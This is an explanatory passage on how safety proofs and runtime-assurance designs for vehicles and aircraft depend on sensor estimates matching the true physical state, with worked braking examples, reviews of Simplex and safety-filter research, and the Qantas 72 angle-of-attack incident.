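# Safety proofs about the estimated state and about the true physical state

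## What does a safety certificate for a command say, and about which state?

A control system measures a physical process, computes a command from the measurements and sends it to a device that acts on the process, such as a brake, valve or rudder. Where a wrong command can injure people, engineers try to prove mathematically that a command, or every command a program can issue, keeps the system out of danger. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) lists ground robots, railway systems and the next-generation aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X among the designs that researchers have verified with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

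A safety proof for a command concerns physical quantities such as distance and speed. The computer that issues or approves the command has only estimates of these quantities from sensors and software, and the estimates can be wrong. So it matters whether a proof covers the car's actual distance and speed or only the computer's estimates of them. The link between the two is usually assumed without proof.

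### The control loop

Engineers call the physical thing under control the plant. For a car approaching an obstacle, the plant is the car together with the gap in front of it. Sensors measure some of the plant's properties. An estimator, software that combines readings across sensors and over time, produces a state estimate, such as "37 m to the obstacle, 20 m/s". The controller computes a command from this estimate. The actuator, here the engine or the brakes, carries out the command and changes the plant, and the sensors then take new readings.

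In many designs, a gate just before the actuator lets a command through only if a stated safety condition holds. Otherwise, a simpler fallback controller supplies the command, typically something like full braking. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, model an automated driving feature in which a nominal controller requests an acceleration and a safety controller passes the request on or overrides it. The proof only has to cover the safety controller, which makes the final decision, so the nominal controller can stay a black box. *Simplex* designs and safety filters simplify the proof in the same way. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) goes further by giving a bound on the probability of executing an unsafe proposal that stays the same even if an adversary replaces the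 proposing program mid-run.

In the logic that Platzer describes, a state assigns a real number to every variable in the model. The true state, x, consists of the actual values of the physical quantities that determine whether harm occurs. The state estimate, x̂ (read "x-hat"), consists of the values that the sensors and the estimator report for those quantities.

A safety certificate is a proof, or a condition that the gate checks, showing that a given command keeps the system safe when it starts in a given state. Certificates for single commands usually rely on an invariant, which is a condition on the state that implies safety and, once true, stays true under the permitted commands. According to Selvaraj and colleagues, using an invariant requires showing that it holds at the start, that one pass through the loop preserves it, and that it implies the safety requirement. Such a proof covers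 any number of passes, so in each cycle the gate only has to check that the command preserves the invariant.

### A car, an obstacle and one inequality

*Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Xiang, Fulton and Chong, 2021) uses an example from Platzer's work that is small enough to follow by hand. A car drives at speed v straight toward an obstacle at distance d. It can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B. The control software runs at least once every ε seconds, and the acceleration stays fixed between runs. As *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) explains, ε is only an upper limit, so a proof for this model also covers software that reacts sooner.

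The model is a hybrid program, which mixes ordinary program steps with differential equations for the physics. It has the form (ctrl; plant)\*, meaning a control decision followed by a stretch of motion, repeated any number of times. The safety claim has the form P → [α]Q, which means that if P is true at the start, then Q is true after every possible run of the program α. Here Q is d > 0, which means no collision, and P includes 2Bd > v².

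The condition 2Bd > v² is the familiar stopping-distance rule. A car braking at rate B from speed v needs v²/2B metres to stop, so the condition holds exactly when the gap d is longer than the stopping distance. It also serves as the invariant. Full braking over s metres reduces both 2Bd and v² by 2Bs, so the margin 2Bd − v² does not change. Accelerating at rate A over s metres also reduces 2Bd by 2Bs but increases v² by 2As, so the margin shrinks by 2(A+B)s.

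Braking is therefore always allowed in the model, and acceleration needs a test. In one cycle of ε seconds the accelerating car covers s = vε + ½Aε² metres. Putting this into 2(A+B)s gives the loss of margin, and the test requires the present margin to exceed it:

2Bd > v² + (A+B)(Aε² + 2vε)

On the right, v² represents the distance the car needs to stop from its current speed. The factor (Aε² + 2vε) is twice the distance it will cover in one cycle of acceleration. The factor (A+B) is there because each of those metres both uses up the gap and adds speed that the brakes must later remove.

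If A = 2 m/s², B = 6 m/s², ε = 0.1 s and v = 20 m/s, then v² is 400. The bracket (Aε² + 2vε) is 0.02 + 4 = 4.02, and multiplying it by A + B = 8 gives 32.16. The test becomes 12d > 432.16, or d > 36.01 m. The stopping distance from 20 m/s is 33.33 m, and the remaining 2.68 m allows for 0.1 s of acceleration.

### One variable for the road and the reading

The inequality leaves unclear whether d and v are physical quantities or sensor readings. In the differential equations, v is the physical speed, since it changes the physical distance, but in the acceleration test it is a value the software can look up. Xiang and colleagues observe that hybrid programs "typically conflate" the two by using a single variable for both the quantity in the world and the value the sensor delivers.

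Other models also fail to distinguish the estimated state from the true one. *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems* (Martins, Platzer and Leite, 2019) discusses a model of an aircraft that may descend for one second at 1,000 feet per second only if its altitude exceeds 1,000 feet. The usual formula makes the descent depend on the actual altitude, but a pilot has only a noisy altimeter. In the driving model of Selvaraj and colleagues, perception sends the controller an obstacle position x_c, and the requirement in the proof is that the car never passes x_c. If perception puts the obstacle in the wrong place, the car can satisfy this requirement and still hit something.

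Xiang and colleagues repair the car model by splitting each variable into a physical and a sensed version, so speed becomes v_p and v_s, and distance becomes d_p and d_s. The differential equations and the no-collision condition use the physical variables, and the acceleration test uses the sensed ones. At the start of each control step, the assignments v_s := v_p and d_s := d_p set the sensed values equal to the physical ones. With these assignments, the new model is equivalent to the old one, and the safety proof still holds.

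These assignments express an assumption about hardware, that the sensor delivers exactly the physical value in every cycle. A programmer could not implement them, because software cannot read v_p. The proof needs the assumption to show that a cycle of acceleration preserves the invariant. The gate checked an inequality in d_s and v_s, and the proof must derive the same inequality in d_p and v_p, which determine whether a collision occurs. When Xiang and colleagues model a compromised speed sensor by replacing v_s := v_p with an assignment of an arbitrary value, the safety property no longer holds.

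A modest sensor error can cause a crash. Suppose the car is doing 20 m/s, the distance sensor reads 37 m and the obstacle is really 34 m away. Since 37 exceeds 36.01, the test passes and the car accelerates for one cycle. It is now 31.99 m from the obstacle at 20.2 m/s, and even with full braking from there it hits the obstacle at about 4.9 m/s. The true margin was 12 × 34 − 400 = 8, and the cycle reduced it by 32.16. That left a shortfall of 24.16, whose square root is the impact speed.

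Every step of the proof is still correct, but the theorem is about a program that contains the line d_s := d_p, and the car on the road was not running that program. Yet the true state satisfied the theorem's starting condition, since 408 is greater than 400. If the car had braked at once, it would have stopped about 0.67 m short, but the certified approval of the acceleration made the collision unavoidable.

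### Three statements about one command

Write Safe(x, u) for "command u, applied for one cycle from state x, preserves the invariant". For acceleration this is the inequality above. U(x̂) is the uncertainty set, the set of true states regarded as possible given the estimate and an assumed error bound. A certificate for u might then amount to any of the following:

- **Safe(x̂, u):** the command is safe from the state that the estimator reports.
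- **For every x′ in U(x̂), Safe(x′, u):** the command is safe from every state in the uncertainty set.
- **Safe(x, u):** the command is safe from the state the plant is actually in.

A gate can evaluate Safe(x̂, u) directly, as it did in the car example. It can often also evaluate the condition over the whole set. The passengers care about Safe(x, u), but the gate cannot evaluate it because x is not one of its inputs.

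Safe(x, u) follows from a checked statement only if the state premise also holds. This is an assumption, made outside the proof, about how the true state x relates to the estimate x̂. If the proof covers every state in the uncertainty set U(x̂), the premise is that x lies in that set. If it covers only Safe(x̂, u), the premise is that x equals x̂, which is a much stronger assumption.

A proof about the software alone cannot establish that accelerating is safe in the true physical state. Suppose the obstacle on one road is 37 m away and the sensor is exact, while on another road the obstacle is 34 m away and the sensor reads 3 m too long. The estimate is 37 m in both cases, so the controller and the gate run the same instructions on the same inputs and produce the same output. Anything provable about that software alone is therefore true on both roads, but Safe(x, accelerate) is true at 37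 m and false at 34 m. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Rakow, 2023) includes the same limitation in a general model of autonomous systems. In that model, what the system treats as knowledge is only firm belief, because the system cannot access the ground truth.

Checking the whole set is still very useful because it replaces the assumption that the estimate is exact, which is almost never true, with the assumption that the true state lies in the set, which can be. Suppose the manufacturer guarantees the distance sensor to within ±3 m. The acceleration test is hardest to pass at the shortest distance in the set, so the gate only needs to check that one. The reading minus 3 m must exceed 36.01 m, so the reading must be above 39.01 m. The reading of 37 m now fails, the fallback brakes, and the car stops short of the obstacle at 34 m. If the speed reading may also be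 off by ±0.5 m/s, the worst case is 20.5 m/s, which raises the required true distance to 37.77 m and the required reading to about 40.8 m.

In practice, the gate still checks the estimate, but against a stricter threshold. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives a general form of this method, which shrinks the safe set so that if the estimate is inside the smaller set, the true state is inside the original one.

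The stricter threshold is only as reliable as the bound on sensor error. Suppose the sensor reads 39.5 m when the obstacle is 34.5 m away, an error of 5 m where the stated maximum is 3 m. The gate finds every state in its set safe and approves the acceleration, and the car hits the obstacle at about 4.3 m/s.

### The premise inside published theorems

Recent work in control theory tends to state its premise about the true state explicitly, though often in a definition, where it is easy to miss. In *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026) attach to each estimate a bounded set of states B(x̂, t), and call the estimate consistent at time t if the true state lies in that set. Their method uses a control barrier function, a function that is non-negative on the safe states, together with a limit on how fast a command may let it fall. They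 prove that a controller which respects the limit for every safe state in B(x̂, t) keeps the true state safe "for any consistent estimate", so the guarantee assumes that the true state lies in B(x̂, t). *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (2026) states its corresponding premise in one line, as the condition that the estimation error x − x̂ belongs to a known set.

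The condition in the theorem of Nanayakkara and colleagues covers only states that are in both the uncertainty set and the safe set. This restriction is legitimate because a working controller never lets the true state leave the safe set, and it avoids needless caution. But if the two sets do not overlap, there is nothing to check, and in their one-dimensional example every command then passes, including the worst one available. While the system is safe, a consistent estimate guarantees an overlap because the true state is in both sets. If the estimate's error exceeds its bound, the sets may not overlap.

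A guarantee can also be probabilistic. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) guarantees that the true state avoids the obstacle over a whole time horizon with probability at least 1 − α. This still requires a premise about the estimation error, but the premise is now about how often the error stays within its bound. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) takes a similar approach. A positive certificate in its method covers only the system's belief, meaning the estimate and its reported uncertainty, and "says nothing deterministic about the true position". The paper's probability bound for the true position holds at each moment separately, and it assumes that the errors follow a bell curve whose spread the estimator reports correctly.

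Paudel and Borquez also tested filters that were computed for an exactly known state but given estimates instead. In one simulation, a car drove away from a position beacon and toward an obstacle, and its measurements grew noisier with distance. No wind or other disturbance acted on the car, so estimation error alone caused the failures. It collided in 93.4% of 2,000 runs without any filter and in 61.3% with the exact-state filter. A simulated quadrotor under worst-case wind collided in 70.8% of runs with an exact-state filter. These rates depend on the chosen noise levels and starting positions, so they don't predict any real vehicle's accident rate, but they show that a filter designed for exact states can lose most of its value when given estimates. This happens because, as in the car example, the true state may already be inside the unsafe region by the time the estimate reaches its boundary.

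*Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much sensing error the proved car design can tolerate. With A, B and ε all set to 1, it can tolerate none, because the acceleration test is exactly as strict as the no-collision condition requires, which leaves "no room for sensing errors". The paper then adds a bounded error to the program, so that the sensed speed may take any value within 1 m/s of the physical speed, and the original controller is no longer safe. A more cautious controller adds 2 m/s to the sensed speed before applying the test. If it also starts with a correspondingly larger gap, the car stays more than 2 m from the obstacle with perfect sensors and more than 0.5 m from it with a faulty speed sensor. This is another form of the condition over the uncertainty set, and the proof now includes the 1 m/s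 bound as an explicit assumption that someone can question.

### Two other premises

Even when the state is known exactly, a sound proof can miss the harm if its dynamics premise or its specification premise is false. The dynamics premise is that the plant moves as the equations describe. It fails on a wet road where the brakes achieve 4 m/s² instead of the assumed 6, so that stopping from 20 m/s takes 50 m instead of 33.3 m. The specification premise is that the proved condition captures the harm in question. It fails if that harm includes a truck hitting the braking car from behind, which the condition d > 0 does not cover.

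Errors in a model can be hard to spot. Selvaraj and colleagues describe a controller that never brakes but can still be proved safe, because the modelled environment moves every obstacle out of its way. Errors in the dynamics premise can be at least partly remedied at run time. Platzer describes monitors, themselves proved correct, that carry a safety proof over from the model to the running system. But such a monitor relies on sensor readings to check the plant's motion, so even a check on the dynamics premise depends on the state premise being true.

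## Where do Simplex and other runtime assurance designs rely on the state being right?

The Simplex architecture was developed for operators of industrial plants who wanted to install new control software without halting production or first proving the software safe. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) described a way to do this in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*. They demonstrated it on a system for plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing. In 2001 Lui Sha, a co-author of that paper, generalised the idea in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation for a committee that Sha chaired, describes Simplex as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

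Simplex pairs an unverified controller with a verified fallback, and a decision module switches between them. Its switching rule lets the unverified controller's command through as long as the fallback could still keep the plant safe when starting from the state that command leads to. Checking only that the next state is harmless would not be enough, since a car can be undamaged a metre from a wall but moving too fast to stop.

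The designers therefore need to know which states the fallback can recover from. If the plant's equations and the safety limits are linear, they can compute the fallback and the switching rule by solving a linear matrix inequality, a standard type of optimisation problem. There is no such direct method for nonlinear systems. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) says this has kept Simplex from wider use.

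### One control cycle

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, give the complete logic of a Simplex controller for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of a planned path along a sidewalk. The state consists of the robot's sideways distance from the path and the angle between its heading and the path. The design has several fallback controllers with different settings, and the logic runs every 50 milliseconds. The paper writes the state as x throughout, but on a robot every step of the logic uses the estimate x̂.

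| Step | What it computes from the estimate | What can go wrong if the estimate is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified controller | A proposed command | The command is poor, and the switching test has to catch it |
| Switching test | The state to which the command leads, and whether a fallback can recover from there | An unsafe command passes, or a safe one fails |
| Choice of recovery region | The curvature of the path near the robot | The test uses a region that does not fit the bend ahead |
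| Fallback's feedback law | A steering command that reduces the sideways distance and the heading error | The fallback steers toward the wrong line |
| Change of fallback | Whether a faster fallback could safely take over | A fallback takes over in a state from which it cannot recover |
| Handing back control | A measure of how far the robot still is from its path | The unverified controller returns before the robot has recovered |

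Only the first of these steps can tolerate a wrong state, because the safety proof assumes nothing about the unverified controller. The other five belong to the part of the system that is supposed to be trustworthy.

A single localisation fault can defeat the safety check, the fallback and the hand-back rule together. If the localisation software places the robot 1.2 m to the right of its true position, the fallback steers the robot to a line 1.2 m to the left of the real path, outside the permitted strip, and holds it there. The hand-back rule uses the same estimate, which now places the robot on its path, so the decision module treats the recovery as complete.

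Some fallbacks depend less on the estimated state. A car that responds to danger by braking as hard as it can needs no distance reading to do so. A wrong distance can still make it brake too late, as in the earlier example of the obstacle at 34 m, but cannot make it steer somewhere dangerous. Most fallbacks have to do more than brake, and their control laws usually use the same estimated state as the switching test.

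Designs also differ in when they return control to the main controller. An unlatched system does so as soon as the danger condition stops holding, so one false reading can end a recovery early. A latched system keeps the fallback controller running until a separate release condition holds, such as a person having reviewed the problem. Latching helps against a brief glitch, but it gives little extra protection against a lasting error if the release condition is computed from the same faulty sensor.

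Jäger and colleagues first tested their controller in simulations that followed the proof's equations exactly. They reversed the unverified controller's steering and used a switching test that looked only one control period ahead. In 4,000 runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 m from its path. They then used a more realistic simulator with wheel slip, a noisy gyroscope and one position fix per second. With the same one-period prediction, the simulated robot strayed by up to 3.3 m, and the physical robot strayed by up to 11.4 m on circular tracks. Looking fifteen periods ahead kept the physical robot within 0.69 m of its path on those tracks.

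The paper attributes the failures to dynamics that the model leaves out, and proposes adding wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits to the proof. The proof has no term for localisation error. The realistic simulator introduced wheel slip and gyroscope noise together, so its results cannot separate their effects. Its position fixes were also exact, so it did not test an offset like the 1.2 m above. The paper explicitly assumes that the decision module has correct information about the path's curvature for the whole time a recovery could take. It states no comparable assumption about the robot's position and heading, which enter the algorithm as "State x".

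### Explicit sets, simulated recoveries and filters

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) is a tutorial on the family of designs that includes Simplex. It defines a runtime assurance mechanism as a function that takes a state and a desired command and returns the command that goes to the plant. The tutorial's constraint set contains every state that breaks no safety rule at the moment. Its safe set is the part of the constraint set containing states from which a given controller can keep the system inside the constraint set forever. A car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set but not in the safe set.

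For an explicit safe set, the designer finds a function h such that the state x is in the set exactly when h(x) ≥ 0, and the computer evaluates h during operation. The tutorial's main example is an object that approaches an obstacle and can brake at a rate of at most 1. If d is the distance and v the approach speed, then h = 2d − v², which is the stopping-distance margin 2Bd − v² from the car example with B = 1. In the Simplex version, the computer predicts the state one step ahead under the desired command and substitutes the fallback's command if the predicted state is outside the set.

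For complicated vehicles, finding a large set with a usable formula can be intractable. An implicit safe set replaces the formula with a simulation. Starting from x, the computer simulates the fallback's recovery manoeuvre for T seconds and accepts x if two conditions hold:

- every simulated state up to time T lies in the constraint set, and
- the state at time T lies in a known backup set, in which the fallback can keep the system indefinitely.

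The backup set might consist of states in which a car is parked at a safe distance or an aircraft is circling clear of obstacles. The simulation starts from x, so an error in x shifts the whole predicted path, and an error in speed causes a position error that grows with time. If the estimated speed is 0.5 m/s too low, a vehicle at constant speed will be 5 m further along after 10 seconds than predicted. Hobbs and colleagues warn that these predictions can become more sensitive to noise as the recovery path gets longer. A larger backup set shortens the simulation but takes more work to find in advance.

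A safety filter changes the command gradually instead of switching to a fallback. Hobbs and colleagues describe one type, which they call an active set invariance filter. At each moment, it solves a small optimisation problem to find the command u closest to the desired command u_des, minimising ‖u − u_des‖² subject to a barrier condition that limits how fast h may fall.

In the example with the obstacle, the distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so h changes at rate −2v(1 + u). One possible barrier condition says that h may fall no faster than its own present value:

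2v(1 + u) ≤ 2d − v²

With an estimated distance of 1 m and a speed of 1 m/s, the right-hand side is 1, and the filter requires u ≤ −0.5, which means braking at half strength or more. If the true distance is only 0.6 m, the right-hand side should be 0.2 and the filter should require u ≤ −0.9. So a filter can accept a braking command that is too weak well before the object reaches the edge of the safe set. If the sensor keeps overstating the distance by 0.4 m and the unverified controller keeps pushing forward, the object reaches the obstacle while the estimated distance is still 0.4 m.

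All five algorithms printed in the tutorial take the "current state" as an input. The formula, the simulation and the optimisation problem all use the state, but none of them establishes that it is correct.

### Disturbances are a different kind of uncertainty

The tutorial has a section on assurance under uncertainty, but its mathematics does not deal with errors in the measured state. It adds a disturbance w to the equation of motion:

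ẋ = f(x) + g₁(x)u + g₂(x)w

The left-hand side is the rate at which the state changes, u is the command, and w can take any value in a bounded set, such as all gusts up to a given strength. A robust filter allows only commands that satisfy the barrier condition for every such w. If the set of disturbances has flat sides and corners, checking the corners is enough. The condition accounts for every disturbance in the set, but only at a single state x, which the filter treats as known.

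The implicit version comes closer to handling sensor error. It uses the reachable set R(t; A), which contains every state the plant could be in after t seconds if it starts in the set A. A could contain every true state compatible with an uncertain reading, but the tutorial's filter starts from the single point x. Other filters allow for estimation error, but they assume a bound on it.

A margin for disturbances may happen to cover a sensor error as well, but it may not cover both at once. Suppose a tailwind or downhill slope can add as much as 0.5 m/s² to the acceleration of the car in the stopping-distance example. The designer can then count on only 5.5 m/s² of braking and must plan for 2.5 m/s² of acceleration. At 20 m/s, the distance required before the car may accelerate rises from 36.01 m to 39.29 m. If the sensor reads 40 m when the obstacle is 37 m away, the test passes, and on a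 calm, level road the car can still stop in time. With the full disturbance, it hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s.

Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha write in *RSimplex* that Simplex deals well with software failures, but that a physical failure can change the plant's dynamics so that the original design no longer works. Their extension addresses both kinds of failure. A damaged wing, for example, changes the aircraft's dynamics. A faulty altimeter leaves them unchanged but gives the controller a wrong state, so a better model of the aircraft would not reveal its true altitude.

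### A theorem that trusts neither controller

Mehmood and colleagues' Black-Box Simplex architecture removes one of the strongest requirements of Simplex, that the fallback controller be verified in advance. The fallback generates a sequence of commands that starts with the unverified controller's command and continues with a recovery plan. The decision module simulates this sequence from the current state. If the sequence would keep the system safe permanently, the module stores it and sends its first command to the plant. Otherwise, it discards the new sequence and continues with the one it already has.

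The safety theorem assumes that the system starts with a stored sequence that is permanently safe from its initial state. It also assumes that the decision module is correct, meaning that it accepts a sequence at state x only if the sequence is permanently safe from x. Under these assumptions, the system stays safe whatever the two controllers output. The proof is by induction. If the stored sequence is permanently safe now, then after its first command runs, the rest is permanently safe from the next state, and only another permanently safe sequence can replace it.

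Mehmood and colleagues use the term trusted computing base for the classical architecture, where it includes the fallback controller and the decision module. They give no such list for their own design. Under the theorem, the fallback controller no longer has to be trusted, but the decision module still does. The decision module also needs an accurate model of the plant, an assumption they state and note that conventional control theory shares. The sensors and the estimator must be trusted too, although the paper does not mention them at that point. Like the original car model, the theorem uses a single x for both the state that the decision module reads and the state that determines what the plant does next.

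Once the decision module in Black-Box Simplex has stored a recovery sequence, it can carry it out without reading the state again. A sensor fault that begins later therefore cannot misdirect the recovery, though it could misdirect the delivery robot's steering. However, the decision module may use a false reading to replace a good sequence with a bad one. Its definition of correctness allows it to reject every proposal, so it could stop accepting new sequences at the first sign of sensor trouble and preserve the guarantee, provided that the last sequence it accepted was safe from the true state.

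Small initial errors can also grow when a plan runs without feedback. Mehmood and colleagues simulated seven robots crossing a circle, with errors of up to 0.1 units in each position and velocity given to the decision module. Over the plan's 12 steps of 0.3 seconds, the velocity error can add 0.36 units to the initial position error, for a total of 0.46. The modified decision module checked the whole uncertainty set of resulting states, which took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop. This check assumes that the initial errors are within the 0.1 bounds.

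The paper's aircraft simulations show that a precise gate can leave little room for position error. In a simulation with four aircraft, an older collision-avoidance method kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet. Mehmood and colleagues rightly count this as an advantage, since the gate interferes less with the aircraft's routes. But when fifteen simulated F-16s had to cross a circle while staying at least 1,500 feet apart, the closest pair came within 1,500.5 feet, which leaves only half a foot for position error. With a larger error, the proved separation might not hold, though that would not mean a collision, since the standard for a near mid-air collision is 500 feet.

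Much recent work on Simplex also tries to make it less restrictive. Jäger and colleagues enlarge the region in which the unverified controller may operate. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, also address the size of the safe operating region, and criticise existing fallback designs because they set no real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous trajectory. These goals are sensible, but a gate that intervenes later has less margin left to absorb a sensor error that its designers did not account for.

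### Integrity monitoring in the F-16

Because sensors fail, engineers of working systems usually add integrity monitoring, which checks the equipment and data that the safety system depends on. Hobbs and colleagues describe how this works in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

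Auto GCAS is a Simplex design with an implicit safe set, and the pilot is its unverified controller. The system predicts the path the aircraft would take if the recovery began now and compares it with stored terrain data. If the path meets the terrain plus a buffer, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and then pulls 5 g. This manoeuvre is simple, but it depends heavily on the state because the system must correctly determine which way is up. If the inertial navigation unit gives the wrong roll angle, the aircraft could roll upside down and pull toward the ground. Hobbs and colleagues give this as an example of a failure that the design has to prevent.

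The developers ranked their requirements in an order that may seem surprising:

1. do no harm,
2. do not interfere, and
3. prevent collisions.

Under the first heading, subsystem monitors must detect failures and report them to Auto GCAS, which must not start an automatic recovery while a supporting subsystem has failed. A set of hardware and software tests called System Wide Integrity Management reduces the risk that one failed part causes a dangerous manoeuvre. The second heading includes a requirement that the terrain data be accurate and detailed enough for safe operation without needless interventions.

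Switching the safety system off after a fault makes sense in a fighter with a pilot, who can usually still fly the aircraft. Doing the same in an uncrewed vehicle would leave it with only the unverified controller. The vehicle instead needs an action that remains safe without the failed sensor, such as stopping or completing a stored recovery plan.

Integrity monitoring also depends on detecting the fault. Hobbs and colleagues mention checks for values outside a reasonable range and for missing "heartbeats", the signals that show a component is still running. They also describe a separate failure monitor for failed or outdated sensor signals, meant to keep the safety system from acting on incorrect state information. These checks can catch a dead sensor, a frozen reading or an impossible altitude. They would probably miss a distance sensor that reports 37 m instead of 34 m, because both values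 are plausible and the sensor is still sending data.

Larger safety buffers would protect against more of these plausible errors, but they would also trigger more unnecessary recoveries. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew toward the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the 2016 dive, the aircraft lost more than 900 feet per second on average. At that rate, every 100 feet by which the system overestimated its height above the terrain would use up about a tenth of a second. Underestimates cause false alarms. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

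### Making someone responsible for the state

ASTM International, a standards organisation, based F3269, the first standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft, on the Simplex architecture. A second edition allows other designs, including safety filters. Hobbs and colleagues associate the standard with an approach that focuses verification on the fallback controller, the safety monitor and the decision logic, so that the complex controller does not have to meet the same demands. Verifying these three components does not ensure that the state they receive as input is correct.

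One way to close this gap is to write the assumption about the state into a contract between components. In assume-guarantee reasoning, which Hobbs and colleagues recommend for verifying complex systems, each component guarantees something about its output if stated assumptions about its input hold. One component's guarantee can then satisfy another's assumption. If a monitor assumes that distance readings are within 3 m of the true distance, the sensor system must guarantee that accuracy, and its developers must provide evidence for it.

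Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want to extend such contracts to vehicles and robots that use large neural networks to interpret their surroundings. In their proposal, a Simplex layer protects the running system. The contract for a perception component would list the conditions under which its output is reliable, such as sensor quality, weather and maximum delay. If those conditions are not met, the component should report its output as unknown or degraded, so that other components do not treat its description of the scene as "unquestionable ground truth". The paper is a research agenda and leaves open how reliably a perception system could detect that the conditions are not met.

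Another approach gives the fallback different sensors. *Secondary Safety Control for Systems with Sector Bounded Nonlinearities* (2025) considers an attacker who can tamper with sensors and actuators, and designs a secondary safety controller that uses only a subset of sensors assumed to be free of attack. False data from the other sensors cannot enter this controller's calculations. The design reduces the number of sensors that engineers have to trust, but its guarantee still depends on correct readings from the chosen subset.

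## What has happened when protection systems acted on a false state?

Automatic protections on aircraft and spacecraft have sometimes acted on a wrong estimate of the state, and investigators have reconstructed several of these events almost second by second. None of these systems had a formal safety proof of the kind described above; their makers relied on methods such as design reviews, failure analysis, simulation and testing. The events are therefore evidence about the state premise rather than about failed proofs. In all four cases below, at least one onboard sensor gave the right value while the software acted on a wrong one.

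The first three cases concern the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift grows with this angle up to a limit, beyond which the wing stalls. Small vanes on the fuselage measure the angle by turning with the airflow. A protection system that pushes the nose down when the angle gets too large can prevent a stall, but if the reading is too high, the system can send an aircraft that isn't near a stall toward the ground.

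### Qantas 72: two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. Its flight control computers had two mechanisms that could push the nose down at a high angle of attack. One prevented stalls, and the other counteracted the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed and high angle of attack. Three vanes measured the angle of attack, each connected to its own air data unit.

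The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published its findings three years later in *In-flight upset* (2011). At 0440:26 UTC, unit 1 began sending intermittent false values, or spikes, and marked the false air data as valid. Some of the spikes put the angle of attack at 50.6°, when the true angle was about 2.3°. The unit's processor had probably attached the value of one quantity to the label of another. The investigators did not find out what triggered this. The other two units worked normally.

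The flight control computers had a filter for such errors, and the ATSB describes how it worked:

1. Every 40 milliseconds, the computer compared the three angles. If one of them differed from the median, the middle value, by more than a set threshold for longer than 1 second, the computer rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. For its control calculations, the computer used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and limited how fast this average could change.
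3. If sensor 1 or 2 differed from the median by more than the threshold, the computer stopped using their current values and held the last valid average for 1.2 seconds.
4. When the 1.2 seconds were over, the computer took the current average of sensors 1 and 2 for one sample, without comparing it with sensor 3 and without limiting the change. Then it returned to step 2.

This timing works for most faults. If a sensor fails permanently, the computer rejects it after 1 second, and sensor 3 has taken its place in the average by the end of the 1.2 seconds. A single short spike is over by then. The unchecked sample in step 4 does harm only if the first spike ends within 1 second and another is under way 1.2 seconds after the first began.

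At 0442:27, the computer averaged 50.6° and 2.3° and used the result, about 26°, as the angle of attack. An angle outside −10° to +30° would have switched the stall protection off, but the computer checked the average, which was within that range, and not the 50.6° reading. The limit on the rate of change, meant to keep sudden errors out, then slowed the return to the correct value.

Both mechanisms responded, one with 4° of nose-down elevator and the other with 6°. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on pitch. The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon and the aircraft lost 650 feet. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

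The ATSB concluded that the commands were consistent with the computers' operating logic. The command suited the estimated state (x̂ = 26°) but was wrong for the true state (x = 2.3°).

Spare computers did not help either. Each flight control computer had two channels, with software written by separate teams from the same specification. The channels read the sensors at slightly different moments, so they disagreed after the first pitch-down, and computer 1 stopped controlling the elevators. At 0445:08 computer 2, now in control, ran the same filter on data from the same faulty unit and pushed the nose down again. The aircraft lost another 400 feet.

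For most quantities, the computers used the median of the three values, which one faulty unit cannot move far. Airbus did not use the median for the angle of attack, and this left the aircraft vulnerable to a single wrong sensor. It avoided the median because sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the fuselage, while sensor 1 is on the left. When the aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong by a similar amount, and the median would then be one of their values instead of the better reading from the left.

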